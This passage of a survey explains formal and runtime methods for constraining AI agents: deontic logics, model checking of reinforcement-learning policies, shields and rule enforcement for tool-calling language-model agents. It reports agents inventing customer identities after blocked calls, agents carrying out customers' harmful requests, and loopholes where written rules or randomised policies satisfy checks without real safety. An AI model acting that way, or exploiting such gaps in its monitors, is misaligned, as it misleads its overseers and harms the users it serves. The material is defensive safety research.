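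The principle behind these cases is "ought implies can", which philosophers often attribute to Kant. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) formalises ten versions of it. The table applies five of them to a duty to ensure that a patient comes to no harm. "Yes" means such a duty could exist.

| "Can" means | Condition | Robot can leave the bottle out or lock it away | Every treatment may fail | The bottle contains only water |
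|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | ◇¬harm | yes | yes | yes |
| Ability | ◇[α]¬harm | yes | no | yes |
| Violability | ◇harm | yes | yes | no |
| Refrainability | ◇[α]¬[α]¬harm | yes | yes | no |
| Control | ◇[α]¬harm ∧ ◇[α]harm | no | no | no |

Horty's logic implies the ability version, so it allows empty duties, such as a duty to prevent a poisoning with water. The violability version rules these out. An auditor who counted fulfilled duties would have to exclude the empty ones, because an agent could fulfil thousands of them without doing anything.

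The control version, which van Berkel and Lyon suggest may be too strong, is unsuitable for a harm constraint because it implies that an agent has a duty to prevent harm only if the agent could also guarantee harm. If the robot had no syringe and could only leave the bottle out or lock it away, it would have no duty to lock it away.

The ability version has a more serious consequence in the column on treatments. If every choice carries some risk of death, no choice guarantees survival, so the agent cannot have a duty to ensure it. Almost every real action carries some risk, so the duty to avoid harm would disappear in nearly all the situations where people want an agent to be careful. The possibility version would allow the duty, but the agent could fulfil it only by luck. It is better to require that the patient receives the treatment with the lowest risk, which a doctor can guarantee.

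### Responsibility for risk when no harm occurs

Gladyshev and colleagues build a logic for statements of this kind. They start by observing that most formal definitions hold an agent responsible only for something that has happened. The law often does not require harm to have occurred. Reckless driving is an offence even if nobody gets hurt, and so is leaving a gun where a child can reach it.

In their models, each state includes the probabilities of the other ways the last action could have turned out. After a patient survives a treatment with a 55% death rate, "the probability of death is 0.55" is still true, so the model preserves the risk that the doctor took. The language has operators for probability, for the result of an action, for what an agent knows and for what was true one step earlier. With a single agent, three of the definitions it can express are:

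- Responsible for the outcome: φ has happened, and one step earlier the agent knew of an action that would have guaranteed ¬φ.
- Did not choose the safest option: one step earlier, the agent knew of an action that would have made φ less likely than it is now.
- Increased the risk: φ is more likely than it was one step earlier, and the agent knew of an action that would not have made it more likely.

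For groups, they add that no smaller group could have done the same.

In their medical example, a patient has a 60% chance of dying without treatment. An AI adviser can prescribe treatment A, B or C, which reduce the risk to 55%, 30% and 10% respectively. In their other example, a self-driving car on a highway has a 0.001% risk of an accident. It can keep its speed, accelerate and raise the risk to 0.005%, or stop in a parking lot and reduce the risk to zero.

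| Choice | Risk | Responsible for the outcome | Did not choose the safest option | Increased the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | no, even if the patient dies | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 30% | no, even if the patient dies | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 10% | no, even if the patient dies | no | no |
| Stop | 0% | no | no | no |
| Keep speed | 0.001% | only if there is an accident | yes | no |
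| Accelerate | 0.005% | only if there is an accident | yes | yes |

The outcome-based definition works badly in both examples. Under it, the adviser is never to blame, because no treatment guarantees survival, and a careful car differs from a fast one only in whether it crashes. The results in the last two columns depend on the action and not on luck.

Neither of the new definitions works for both examples. If the adviser always prescribes A, 55 patients in 100 die instead of 10, yet the adviser has not increased anyone's risk. If the car must always choose the safest option, it can never drive. The difference between the definitions resembles the dispute over how to define harm. "Increased the risk" compares an action with the situation beforehand, much like comparing it with a default of doing nothing, while "did not choose the safest option" compares it with every alternative. Gladyshev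 and colleagues accept that different applications need different definitions and regard the logic as their main contribution.

They also describe a version that tolerates small departures from the safest option. With a tolerance of 0.002 percentage points, the car may keep its speed but may not accelerate. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and an agent that used the same figure for medical treatments would have almost no freedom. They can also express a fixed probability threshold, though they note that laws on endangerment rarely specify a number.

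These definitions leave some loopholes. An agent is responsible only if it knew about the safer action, so an adviser that never learns about treatment C is not responsible for failing to prescribe it, and the formulas do not require it to find out. "Increased the risk" also covers only the last step, so a car that accelerated a minute ago and now holds its higher speed no longer counts as increasing the risk. A stepwise baseline for side effects likewise counts each change only once. A designer can nest the operators to look back any fixed number of steps, but the language cannot express "at some time in the past".

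### Where the duties come from

Horty's logic and its belief-based successor derive duties from a value function that someone has to supply. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do not specify what the values measure. They could represent the total or average welfare of everyone involved, or something that also depends on how welfare is distributed.

In their own example, the anaesthetist's duty depends on the values the designer chooses. With values of 1 for a successful anaesthetic and −1 for a death, she has a duty to give the drug whenever she is more than 50% sure that it will not kill the patient. No hospital would accept that standard. If a death counts as −100, she must be more than 99% sure, and at 90% her duty is to withhold the drug. The logic and every theorem that a program could prove about it are the same under both sets of values.

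An agent's formal duties do not protect against harms that the values omit. Suppose the values for an email assistant measure only how quickly it answers, and forwarding a client's medical file is always faster than writing a summary. Forwarding the file then dominates, so the assistant has a formal duty to disclose the client's records. A correct proof that the assistant always fulfils its duties would therefore show that it always forwards the file.

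A designer could use the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues as the value of each history. But the designer would need a separate causal model to calculate the harm, because a stit tree does not specify which history would have followed if the agent had chosen differently in the same circumstances.

Van Berkel and Lyon instead do without values. In their models, certain histories are ideal for an agent, and the agent's duties are whatever holds in all of them. On the ward, a designer can mark as ideal only the histories in which the robot locks the bottle away. The robot then has a duty to lock it away, however many trips the nurses have to make as a result. This approach suits prohibitions that no benefit should override.

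These models still require someone to decide which histories are ideal. Lyon and van Berkel (2024) report in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* that researchers can convert Horty's models with values into equivalent models without them. The same principles therefore hold in both, so removing the values changes little about the reasoning. Dividing histories only into ideal and non-ideal also gives no way to identify the lesser of two harms. In the case of Bob's car, where hitting either the fence or the stationary vehicle would injure him, the model contains a duty to prefer the fence only if the designer classes hitting it as ideal.

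The logic of Gladyshev and colleagues also has no value function. The designer names the harmful event, and the formulas restrict its probability. This makes it harder to overlook a harm that someone has thought of, and an auditor can read the list of harms. But the formulas do not compare the severity of harms. If treatment C had the lowest risk of death but the highest risk of blindness, the adviser, whatever it prescribed, would be responsible for not minimising one risk or the other.

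### What a program can decide

Lyon and van Berkel provide an algorithm for Horty's dominance ought that accepts any formula and always finishes. If the formula is valid, meaning true in every model, the algorithm produces a proof. Otherwise it produces a counter-model, which is a specific situation where the formula is false. People can inspect either result. They describe three uses:

- Duty checking: does a given duty follow from the agent's rules and the facts?
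- Compliance checking: would a proposed choice comply with the rules?
- Joint fulfilment checking: can the agent still fulfil all its duties together?

Suppose a hospital robot ought to deliver a medicine and ought to keep a fire door shut, but cannot deliver the medicine without opening the door. Together the two duties require something impossible, which contradicts "ought implies can". In Horty's logic, the duties and this fact are therefore inconsistent, and anything can be proved from inconsistent premises, including that the robot ought to poison the patient. A designer should check that all the duties can be fulfilled together before relying on any other result. This logic also cannot describe real conflicts of duty, which some philosophers, including E. J. Lemmon, think people can face.

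The algorithm determines what follows from the rules, not whether the rules are good. It can also be slow. Lyon and van Berkel cite a proof that deciding formulas of basic stit logic is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several, so the time required can grow extremely fast with the length of the formula. They consider such methods better suited to transparent analysis than to decisions an agent must make quickly.

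Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic is decidable too, so a program can in principle determine whether any given formula is valid. The formulas contain no numbers, so they can express full belief, with probability 1, but not the anaesthetist's 90% confidence. A program can use the proof system to confirm general principles, such as "ought implies can". To find out what the anaesthetist should do, it has to calculate expected values in a particular model.

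Checking whether a formula holds in a particular model is usually much easier than deciding whether it holds in all models. Other researchers have checked formulas against models using expected act utilitarian logic, which is related to Horty's logic and also applies to learned policies. Gladyshev and colleagues prove that checking a formula in their own logic takes time at most proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

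The models themselves can be enormous, however, because no state may have more than one predecessor. If two sequences of actions lead to the same situation, the model needs a separate state for each. With three actions at each step and two possible results for each action, a model of ten steps has more than 60 million final states.

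## Checking and correcting a policy before deployment

A tree with millions of branches often comes from a Markov decision process (MDP) with far fewer states, which the agent visits repeatedly. A program can work out what the agent ought to do directly from those states, without building the tree. This requires a language for stating limits on harm in an MDP and a logic that connects those limits to duties.

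### Limits on harm as formulas

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes what happens when an agent follows a fixed policy. Fixing the policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. PCTL has formulas for states and formulas for paths, which are sequences of states:

state formulas: φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | P_J[ψ]

path formulas: ψ ::= X φ | φ U φ | φ U^≤n φ

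Here *p* is a basic fact about a state, such as "collision". P_J[ψ] is true in a state if the paths that start there satisfy ψ with a probability in the range *J*. X φ means that φ holds at the next step. φ₁ U φ₂ means that φ₂ holds at some point and φ₁ holds at every step until then, and U^≤n adds a deadline of *n* steps. As abbreviations, F φ means that φ holds eventually, and G φ means that φ always holds.

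| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_≥0.99[G ¬collision] | With probability at least 0.99, no collision ever occurs |
| P_≤0.01[F^≤100 injury] | The chance of an injury within 100 steps is at most 1% |
| P_≥0.75[¬playground U hospital] | With probability at least 0.75, the agent reaches the hospital without first entering the playground |
| P_≥1[G(spill → P_≥0.95[F^≤5 alarm])] | After any spill, an alarm follows within five steps with probability at least 0.95 |

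A program checks such a formula by solving a set of linear equations. For example, if the delivery robot drives at the person in the doorway with probability 0.25 and otherwise waits, its probability *x* of ever bumping the person satisfies x = 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 × x, which gives x = 0.04. The formula P_≤0.04[F bump] is therefore true and P_≤0.03[F bump] is false.

### From rewards to duties

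In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) place these formulas inside expected act utilitarian logic, a version of Horty's logic for agents that face known probabilities. They write ⊗[α cstit: φ] for "agent α ought to see to it that φ", where φ can be a PCTL formula. This avoids the previous section's problem with "ought implies can", because an agent that cannot guarantee safety may still be able to guarantee a 75% chance of it, and so can have a duty to do that.

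To decide whether such a duty holds, we unroll the MDP into a stit tree. Each visit to a state becomes a separate moment, each available action becomes a choice, and each complete run becomes a history whose value is its total discounted reward. The quality of an action *K* is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × max Q(K′)

where the sum runs over the moments *m′* that *K* may lead to, and the maximum over the actions *K′* available there. For a final choice, Q(K) is the expected value of the histories in *K*. Reinforcement learning uses the same quantity, so the best actions in the tree are also the best actions in the MDP, and a program can find them without unrolling anything.

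Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a small tree. The agent first chooses between K₁ and K₂. K₁ always leads to a second choice, between K₃ and K₄.

| Action | What follows | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| K₃ | *A* holds | 7.0 |
| K₄ | *A* does not hold | 6.8 |
| K₁ | a choice between K₃ and K₄ | max(7.0, 6.8) = 7.0 |
| K₂ | *B* holds | 7.5 |

The expected ought works like the belief-based ought but uses known probabilities instead of beliefs. An agent's duties are whatever all its highest-quality actions guarantee. K₂ has the highest quality and guarantees *B*, so the agent ought to see to it that *B*.

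Now suppose the outcome of K₃ is worth 10 instead of 7. The quality of K₁ rises to 10 and K₁ becomes the best action, but the agent still has no duty to see to it that *A*, because after K₁ it could choose K₄. This result doesn't suit an agent that will follow its best policy at every step, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a strategic ought, under which an agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds in every history that an optimal policy allows. The optimal policy here is K₁ followed by K₃, so the agent has a strategic duty to see to it that *A*.

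These duties can be harmful, like the email assistant's duty to disclose a client's records. K₂ makes a third formula *H* true with a probability of at least 0.5, so the agent also has a duty to see to it that P_≥0.5[H], even if *H* stands for harm.

### The model checker

Their program takes an MDP and a formula φ, and determines whether the agent has a strategic duty to see to it that φ.

1. It finds the policy with the highest expected reward by value iteration, a standard algorithm.
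2. It deletes every transition that belongs to an action the policy does not take, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. It passes the chain and φ to Storm, an existing model checker for PCTL, and returns Storm's answer.

If several policies tie for the highest reward, the program checks only one of them. The definition requires φ to hold under all of them, so the program may report a duty that does not exist. This would happen if a safe route and a dangerous one earned the same reward and the program checked only the safe one.

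The largest test used a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and over 3 million transitions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked 20 formulas and list times for seven of them. For those seven, checking a duty took 21 to 25 seconds on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Checking whether any policy could satisfy the formula took 47 to 63 seconds, because the program then has to search the whole MDP rather than one chain. They built the model from recorded runs of the cart, so the results apply to an approximation of the cart.

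Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital. It moves on a grid in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in one of the other three directions. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else, so the policy with the highest reward takes the shortest route, which passes a children's playground. The designers want

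⊗[drone s-stit: P_≥0.75[¬F playground]]

where "s-stit" marks the strategic version. The reward-maximising policy avoids the playground with a probability near 0, so the check fails. In this logic, the failure means that the drone has no duty to avoid the playground, because its rewards do not create one. The designers' rule has to come from somewhere else.

The checker can also establish what an agent ought to do after things go wrong. In a variant of the drone example, a checkpoint carries a high reward, which gives the drone a duty to reach it on the next move with probability at least 0.7. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone north, towards the playground, and confirmed that it then had a duty to return to its starting point with probability at least 0.6.

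### Repairing the drone's policy

When a policy fails the check, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adjust it directly instead of changing the rewards and retraining, because it is hard to predict what new rewards will produce. The policy here consists of 64 probabilities, one for each of four actions in each of 16 cells. For each probability, their program computes how a small increase would change the expected reward and the chance of avoiding the playground. These effects form two gradients, which the program can follow to increase either quantity.

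| Method | What it does | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | maximises reward | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | tries mixtures of the safest policy and the reward-maximising one | near 1 | about 110 |
| Average gradient | follows the average of the two gradients | near 1 | just below 110 |
| Alternating gradient | follows the safety gradient below the threshold and the reward gradient above it | about 0.75 | almost 120 |

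The line search finds no useful compromise, because the best compliant mixture is the safest policy itself. As the mixture moves away from that policy, utility falls at first and recovers only after the chance of avoidance has begun to approach the threshold. The alternating method does better and needs only one gradient per step. But its policy's chance of avoidance fluctuates around the threshold, and stopping at the wrong moment leaves it slightly below. The designer should therefore run the model checker again on the final policy.

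A threshold of 0.75 lets the drone fly biohazardous material over the playground on one trip in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that in practice the threshold should come from a risk analysis. In their results, reaching 0.75 lowers utility by 22 units, and nearly eliminating the remaining crossings lowers it by about 10 more. At this threshold, the alternating method will never produce the safer policy, because it trades any extra safety for reward.

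Another test of the method used 24 random grids where the agent had to discover the rewards as it went. The required probability of avoiding cells with coins, worth 5 points each, was above 0.75. A shield blocked unsafe actions while the agent learned. The average probability of compliance rose but levelled off below the threshold. When the agent followed only the reward gradient with the shield in place, it never learned to avoid the coins, and its probability of compliance without the shield would have been below 0.2.

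### Improving a policy one state at a time

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a formula P_≥λ[Φ U Ψ]. For the drone, the formula could be "reach the hospital without entering the playground, with probability at least 0.75". They consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state.

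The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. It then visits each state in turn and does the following:

1. Compute the probability *x* of satisfying the path formula from every state under the current policy.
2. For each action available in this state, average *x* over the states it may lead to.
3. Discard the actions for which this average is below λ. (If success is already impossible from this state, keep them all.)
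4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if that is an improvement.

The algorithm stops when it goes through all the states without making a change. Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting policy satisfies the formula and is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted change in a single state would increase the reward, though a much better policy may still exist.

In a test with four states, the algorithm raised the policy's value from 69.98 to 71.05, which was the best possible. In a test with six states, it started at 14.64 and stopped at 26.03, although the best policy had a value of 78.71. The starting policy differed from the best one in only one state. The algorithm found an improvement in a different state first, and after that no single change raised the value.

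Occasional random changes can help the search escape a local optimum. On a harder formula for the six-state model, the best setting reached the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs. All the tests ran in under 0.2 seconds, but Makarova and Abbas could identify the true optimum only by trying every policy. The drone example, with 16 cells and four actions in each, already has about 4.3 billion possible policies.

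The proof that every policy the algorithm produces satisfies the formula has a gap. Suppose the wind blows the drone onto the playground with probability 0.2 as it takes off, and otherwise the drone reaches a junction. There it can take a slow route that always avoids the playground or a quick one that avoids it with probability 0.75. The starting policy takes the slow route, so it succeeds with probability 0.8. At the junction, the quick route passes the test in step 3, so the algorithm switches to it. The probability of success falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which violates the formula. Recomputing the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would prevent this.

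Makarova and Abbas also acknowledge the difficulty of saying where the drone's duty comes from, if not from its rewards. They suggest a second, unwritten reward function, but writing it down would first require a logical statement of which histories are best. In practice, the designer imposes the formula. Neither the algorithm nor its proof uses the stit part of the logic, so the program would work equally well without it, though it may help people state and discuss the duty.

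### Whether a constraint should allow a coin toss

Under a limit on harm, the best policy can be random, as it was for the delivery robot. Makarova and Abbas exclude random policies on the grounds that a policy without randomness is often among the best, but that is true of an ordinary MDP, which has no such limit. Suppose the drone can take a short route, with a value of 6 and a 0.4 chance of crossing the playground, or a long route, with a value of 4 and a 0.1 chance. The chance of a crossing must not exceed 0.25.

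| Policy | Value | Chance of crossing | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 6 | 0.4 | no |
| Long route | 4 | 0.1 | yes |
| Fair coin | 5 | 0.25 | yes |

The coin policy is the best one the limit allows, and it leads to about 250 crossings over 1,000 flights instead of 100. The repair methods of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, which adjust probabilities, could produce a similar policy.

One defence of the coin is that the designer agreed to 250 crossings in 1,000 flights. An operator could get the same result without randomness by sending every second flight along the short route. Banning random policies would not prevent the gamble, since the drone could wait for a gust of wind and choose its route by the gust's direction. If 250 crossings are too many, the designer should lower the limit.

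After the coin toss, the drone sets off on a route with a 0.4 risk on half its flights, when it could have taken one with a 0.1 risk. On those flights, P_≤0.25[F playground] was true before the toss but is false after it. The fair coin does not make the children below any safer, and an inspector who sees a drone on the short route cannot tell whether it is obeying the rule.

A mixture of two routes is never safer overall than the safer of the two. The coin here only trades unused allowance for reward. A constraint meant to minimise harm should therefore test each option the policy might select, as well as the policy as a whole. The filter in Makarova and Abbas's algorithm tests each option, and would reject the short route because its probability of avoiding the playground is only 0.6.

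Randomness is easier to justify when it spreads an unavoidable risk. Suppose the only two routes pass different playgrounds, each with a 0.4 chance of a crossing. Tossing a coin exposes each playground to a risk of 0.2, while a fixed route exposes one of them to a risk of 0.4. A limit of 0.25 for each playground would allow the coin toss but neither fixed route. Applying the limit to each route separately would rule out both and ground the drone. The designer has to decide which result is right before choosing the rule.

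### Errors in the rules themselves

All these programs take the formula as given, and it may not express what the designer meant. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider letting the drone cross the playground if it visits a checkpoint, where staff inspect its cargo. They write this as

P_≥0.75[F playground] → P_≥0.9[F checkpoint]

A drone that crossed the playground on 74% of its flights and never visited the checkpoint would satisfy this formula, because the condition before the arrow would be false. This formula also doesn't require the inspection to come first. The formula P_≤0.25[¬checkpoint U playground] is closer to the intention because it limits the chance of reaching the playground without an earlier inspection.

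An industrial example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division, meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas translated the rules into Horty's dominance logic in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) and revised the translation in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021).

| Rule | Result of the translation |
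|---|---|
| Do not hit someone from behind | two readings with different consequences |
| Do not cut in recklessly | translated, with "reckless" left undefined |
| Right of way is given, not taken | implies an unreasonable duty |
| Be careful where visibility is limited | too vague to translate |
| Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another | too vague to translate |
| You need not wait forever for a perfect gap to change lanes | a duty in 2020, a permission in 2021 |

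The first rule could mean that a car ought to see to it that no rear-end collision happens, a duty that no longer applies once a collision is inevitable. The rule could also mean that a car ought not to deliberately ensure a collision, which is much weaker. A car that accelerates towards another obeys this version as long as a crash is probable but not certain.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first translated the rule on right of way as a duty not to proceed unless everyone else has given way. But if a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, the logic implies that it has a duty to make everyone else give way, because that is the only way left to fulfil the original duty. They replaced the formula with "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed". This is equivalent to "it has been granted right of way or it does not proceed", so by their own theorem the sliding car still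 has a duty to see to it that others grant it right of way. Because the rule never requires anyone to give way, and traffic would stop if nobody did, they also added a duty for all the cars as a group to let someone through.

The 2020 translation of the lane-change rule sometimes requires a car to force its way into the next lane, whereas the 2021 translation lets it either force its way in or wait.

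Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism of RSS concerns its underlying principle that a car is responsible only for accidents between itself and others. If a car brakes repeatedly, the driver behind may brake too, and a third car may then hit the second. RSS does not require the first car to refrain from this. In stit logic, refraining from refraining from something is the same as doing it, so they conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others. The conclusion is right, but the proof does not fully cover their example, because the third driver could have kept a safe distance, and so in the logic's strict sense the first car did not see to it that the accident happened.

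Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also checked a published controller for highway driving. The controller prevents all collisions if every car uses it, but the model checker found no duty to avoid collisions in almost any state, because a reckless driver without the controller could always hit the car. They then changed the model so that a collision could happen only if the car refused to yield to an aggressive driver. Assigning a high value to yielding gave the car a duty to avoid a collision at the next step, while assigning a high value to not yielding removed that duty and gave the car permission to drive aggressively.

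## Blocking harmful actions while the agent runs

The programs in the previous section check a policy before anyone uses it, and they need to read the whole policy, such as the drone's table of 64 probabilities. Neural networks that steer robots and language models that run commands have no such table. A designer can instead leave the agent unchanged and check each action just before it takes effect.

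### Shields

A shield is a program that stops an agent from taking unsafe actions while the agent runs. Mohammed Alshiekh and co-authors introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

Building a shield requires a model of the environment and a safety formula, such as "the robot never falls down the stairs". A program then works backwards from the accidents:

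1. Remove every state that breaks the formula.
2. Remove every remaining state in which each available action might lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to remove.

The agent can still stay safe in any of the remaining states. The shield permits an action only if every state the action might lead to is one of these.

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a staircase at a speed of 0 to 3 metres per step. At each step it speeds up by 1, holds its speed or slows down by 1, and then moves. If it is 2 metres from the edge at speed 3, it can no longer avoid falling, because its shortest stop covers 2 + 1 = 3 metres. The program finds this in two passes. It first removes the state "0 metres left, speed 2", because even braking there carries the robot over the edge. It then removes "2 metres left, speed 3", because even braking there leads to the state just removed.

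When the robot is 4 metres from the edge at speed 2, the shield blocks it from speeding up, because that would leave it 1 metre from the edge at speed 3. A rule that checked only the next step would allow the robot to speed up, since it would still be on the landing.

If the robot starts in a safe state, it never falls, whatever the agent tries to do, because each permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action. The shield works without information about the agent's goal or how it makes decisions, but it does need a correct model. If the brakes sometimes fail, the program has to treat failure as a possible result of every attempt to brake, however rare. Every state in which the robot is moving towards the stairs is then unsafe, so the shield keeps the robot parked.

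Nils Jansen and co-authors dealt with this problem by comparing risks. For each action *a* in state *s*, a model checker computes r(s, a), the probability of ever breaking the formula if the agent takes *a* now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits *a* if

δ · r(s, a) ≤ min_b r(s, b)

where the minimum is the risk of the safest available action and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. If three actions carry risks of 2%, 3% and 20%, the shield permits the first two. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest action, and with δ = 0 it permits everything.

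This rule always leaves at least one permitted action, so the agent can always act. However, it does not cap the risk. If the safest action has a 40% risk, a shield with δ = 0.5 also permits one with an 80% risk. If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any, for any δ above 0. It would therefore make the delivery robot wait for every person in the doorway, whereas the 4% limit on bumps let it drive on a quarter of the time. Also, r(s, a) is the risk if the agent acts as carefully as possible later, which the shield does not enforce. An agent that keeps taking the riskiest permitted action can end up with a total risk higher than any of the r(s, a) values.

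### Rules for agents that call tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, look up an order or move money. Building a shield for it would require a model of every database, inbox and person its calls might affect. Nobody has one, so researchers check each proposed call against written rules, a method called runtime enforcement.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for such rules. In their example, a user asks the agent to transfer $100 to her son Bob. The rule has three parts:

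- trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer
- check: the recipient is not a verified family member
- enforce: ask the user to confirm

A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or tell the language model to re-examine its plan. The format is easy to read, but a programmer has to supply the check, and how well the rule works depends on it. If the check only compares first names, a transfer to a colleague called Bob goes through without a question.

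Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all the hazardous actions of simulated household robots, and all the traffic violations in their driving scenarios. The checks took milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards, and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

Many rules are about the order of actions. For example, a shop's agent should identify a customer before revealing an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a language for writing such rules, with terms such as Before, After and Forall. Under one of its rules, the agent can look up an order only after it has searched for the customer by email and found them. The order must also exist and belong to that customer. Agent-C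 checks these last two conditions in the shop's database, so a customer cannot satisfy the rule with a false claim.

It enforces the rules as follows:

1. The language model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the trace, which is the record of all calls so far, and translates the trace and the rules into logic.
3. A solver searches for a way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule.
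4. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the agent could still fulfil all the rules before an accepted call, it still can afterwards. This guarantee is weaker than a shield's. Suppose a rule requires the agent to withdraw money from one account and then pay it into another. Agent-C permits the withdrawal because a payment call could follow, even if the bank is about to reject payments. The rule cannot require the payment to succeed, because an After rule cannot refer to the results of later calls. If the model stops without attempting the payment, Agent-C ends the session with an error, but the money has already left the account.

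The evaluation used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. An agent can achieve 100% conformance by doing nothing, so a second measure is necessary. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define the safe success rate as

SSR = (tasks completed correctly with no safety rule broken) / (all tasks)

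Kamath and colleagues call the same quantity utility. These are their results on the 115 retail tasks:

| Model | Protection | Conformance | Safe success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 77% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93% | 77% |
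| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |

Agent-C usually had the highest safe success rate, although AgentSpec did slightly better with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks. The benefit was larger when customers tried to make the agent break the rules. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without protection and never with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took 44% longer under Agent-C than without protection.

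The 100% compliance result covers only the rules that the researchers wrote down. It is also nearly guaranteed, because the solver enforces those same rules on every call. A written rule can be looser than the shop's policy. For example, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the published rule accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore count as compliant unless something else blocked it. Agent-C also assumes that no other program changes the shop's data while it runs.

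### Predicting violations from past behaviour

Some violations become unavoidable long before they happen, as with the robot at the stairs. A shield uses its model to find the last point at which a violation can still be avoided. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), originally called Pro2Guard, attempts something similar without a complete model by learning from records of the agent's past behaviour.

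Experts first choose a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. The program then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state, and estimates the probability of a move as

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + α) / (n(s) + α k(s))

Here n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from *s* to *s′*, n(s) is the total number of recorded moves from *s*, and k(s) is the number of possible moves from *s*. The small constant α gives every possible move a nonzero probability, even if it has never been recorded. While the agent runs, a PCTL query gives the probability that the agent will stay safe, starting from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

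One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, and it turns the stove off with probability 0.7 and walks out with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8. From the kitchen, its chance *x* of breaking the rule satisfies x = 0.3 × (0.2 + 0.8x), which gives about 0.08. Once it has walked out, the chance is about 0.26, so leaving the room lowers the probability of staying safe from 92% to 74%. With θ = 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot leaves, minutes before the deadline, but with θ = 0.7 it does nothing until the robot has broken the rule.

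In tests with simulated household agents, telling the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but preserved fewer of those tasks. In driving simulations, at a threshold that caused no false alarms, the longest warning came 15.8 seconds before a violation. A typical warning may be much shorter.

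ProbGuard's risk estimate differs from r(s, a) because ProbGuard assumes the agent will keep behaving as it did in the records, even if that behaviour was careless. The estimate may therefore be wrong after an update to the language model or its instructions. It also depends on the experts' list of facts. If the list does not include how long the stove has been on, ProbGuard treats one minute the same as nine.

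### The cost of blocking

Blocking a call prevents a violation but doesn't complete the customer's request, such as a refund or a new flight. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied how agents proceed after a blocked call, using two fairly small models on τ-bench. A language model checked each call and sent rejected ones back for revision. It intercepted up to 94% of the calls that broke the rules, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. Agents seldom found a permitted way to finish after a rejection, and most of the tasks they did complete involved a violation. One common violation was inventing a customer's identity instead of asking for it.

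The safe success rate was just as low without the checker, so the low rate is not evidence that blocking ruined the tasks. The 94% comes from a single model on the retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of safety in language-model agents, give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study.

The low rate may not be inevitable, since even the small Qwen3-8B model safely completed 42% of the retail tasks under Agent-C. The two studies used different rules and different simulated customers, so the gap does not reflect enforcement quality alone.

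He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to make recovery easier by giving the agent a plan that a program has already checked. The language model writes the plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. Before the agent calls any tool, an automated verifier checks three things:

- every call meets the tool's own requirements
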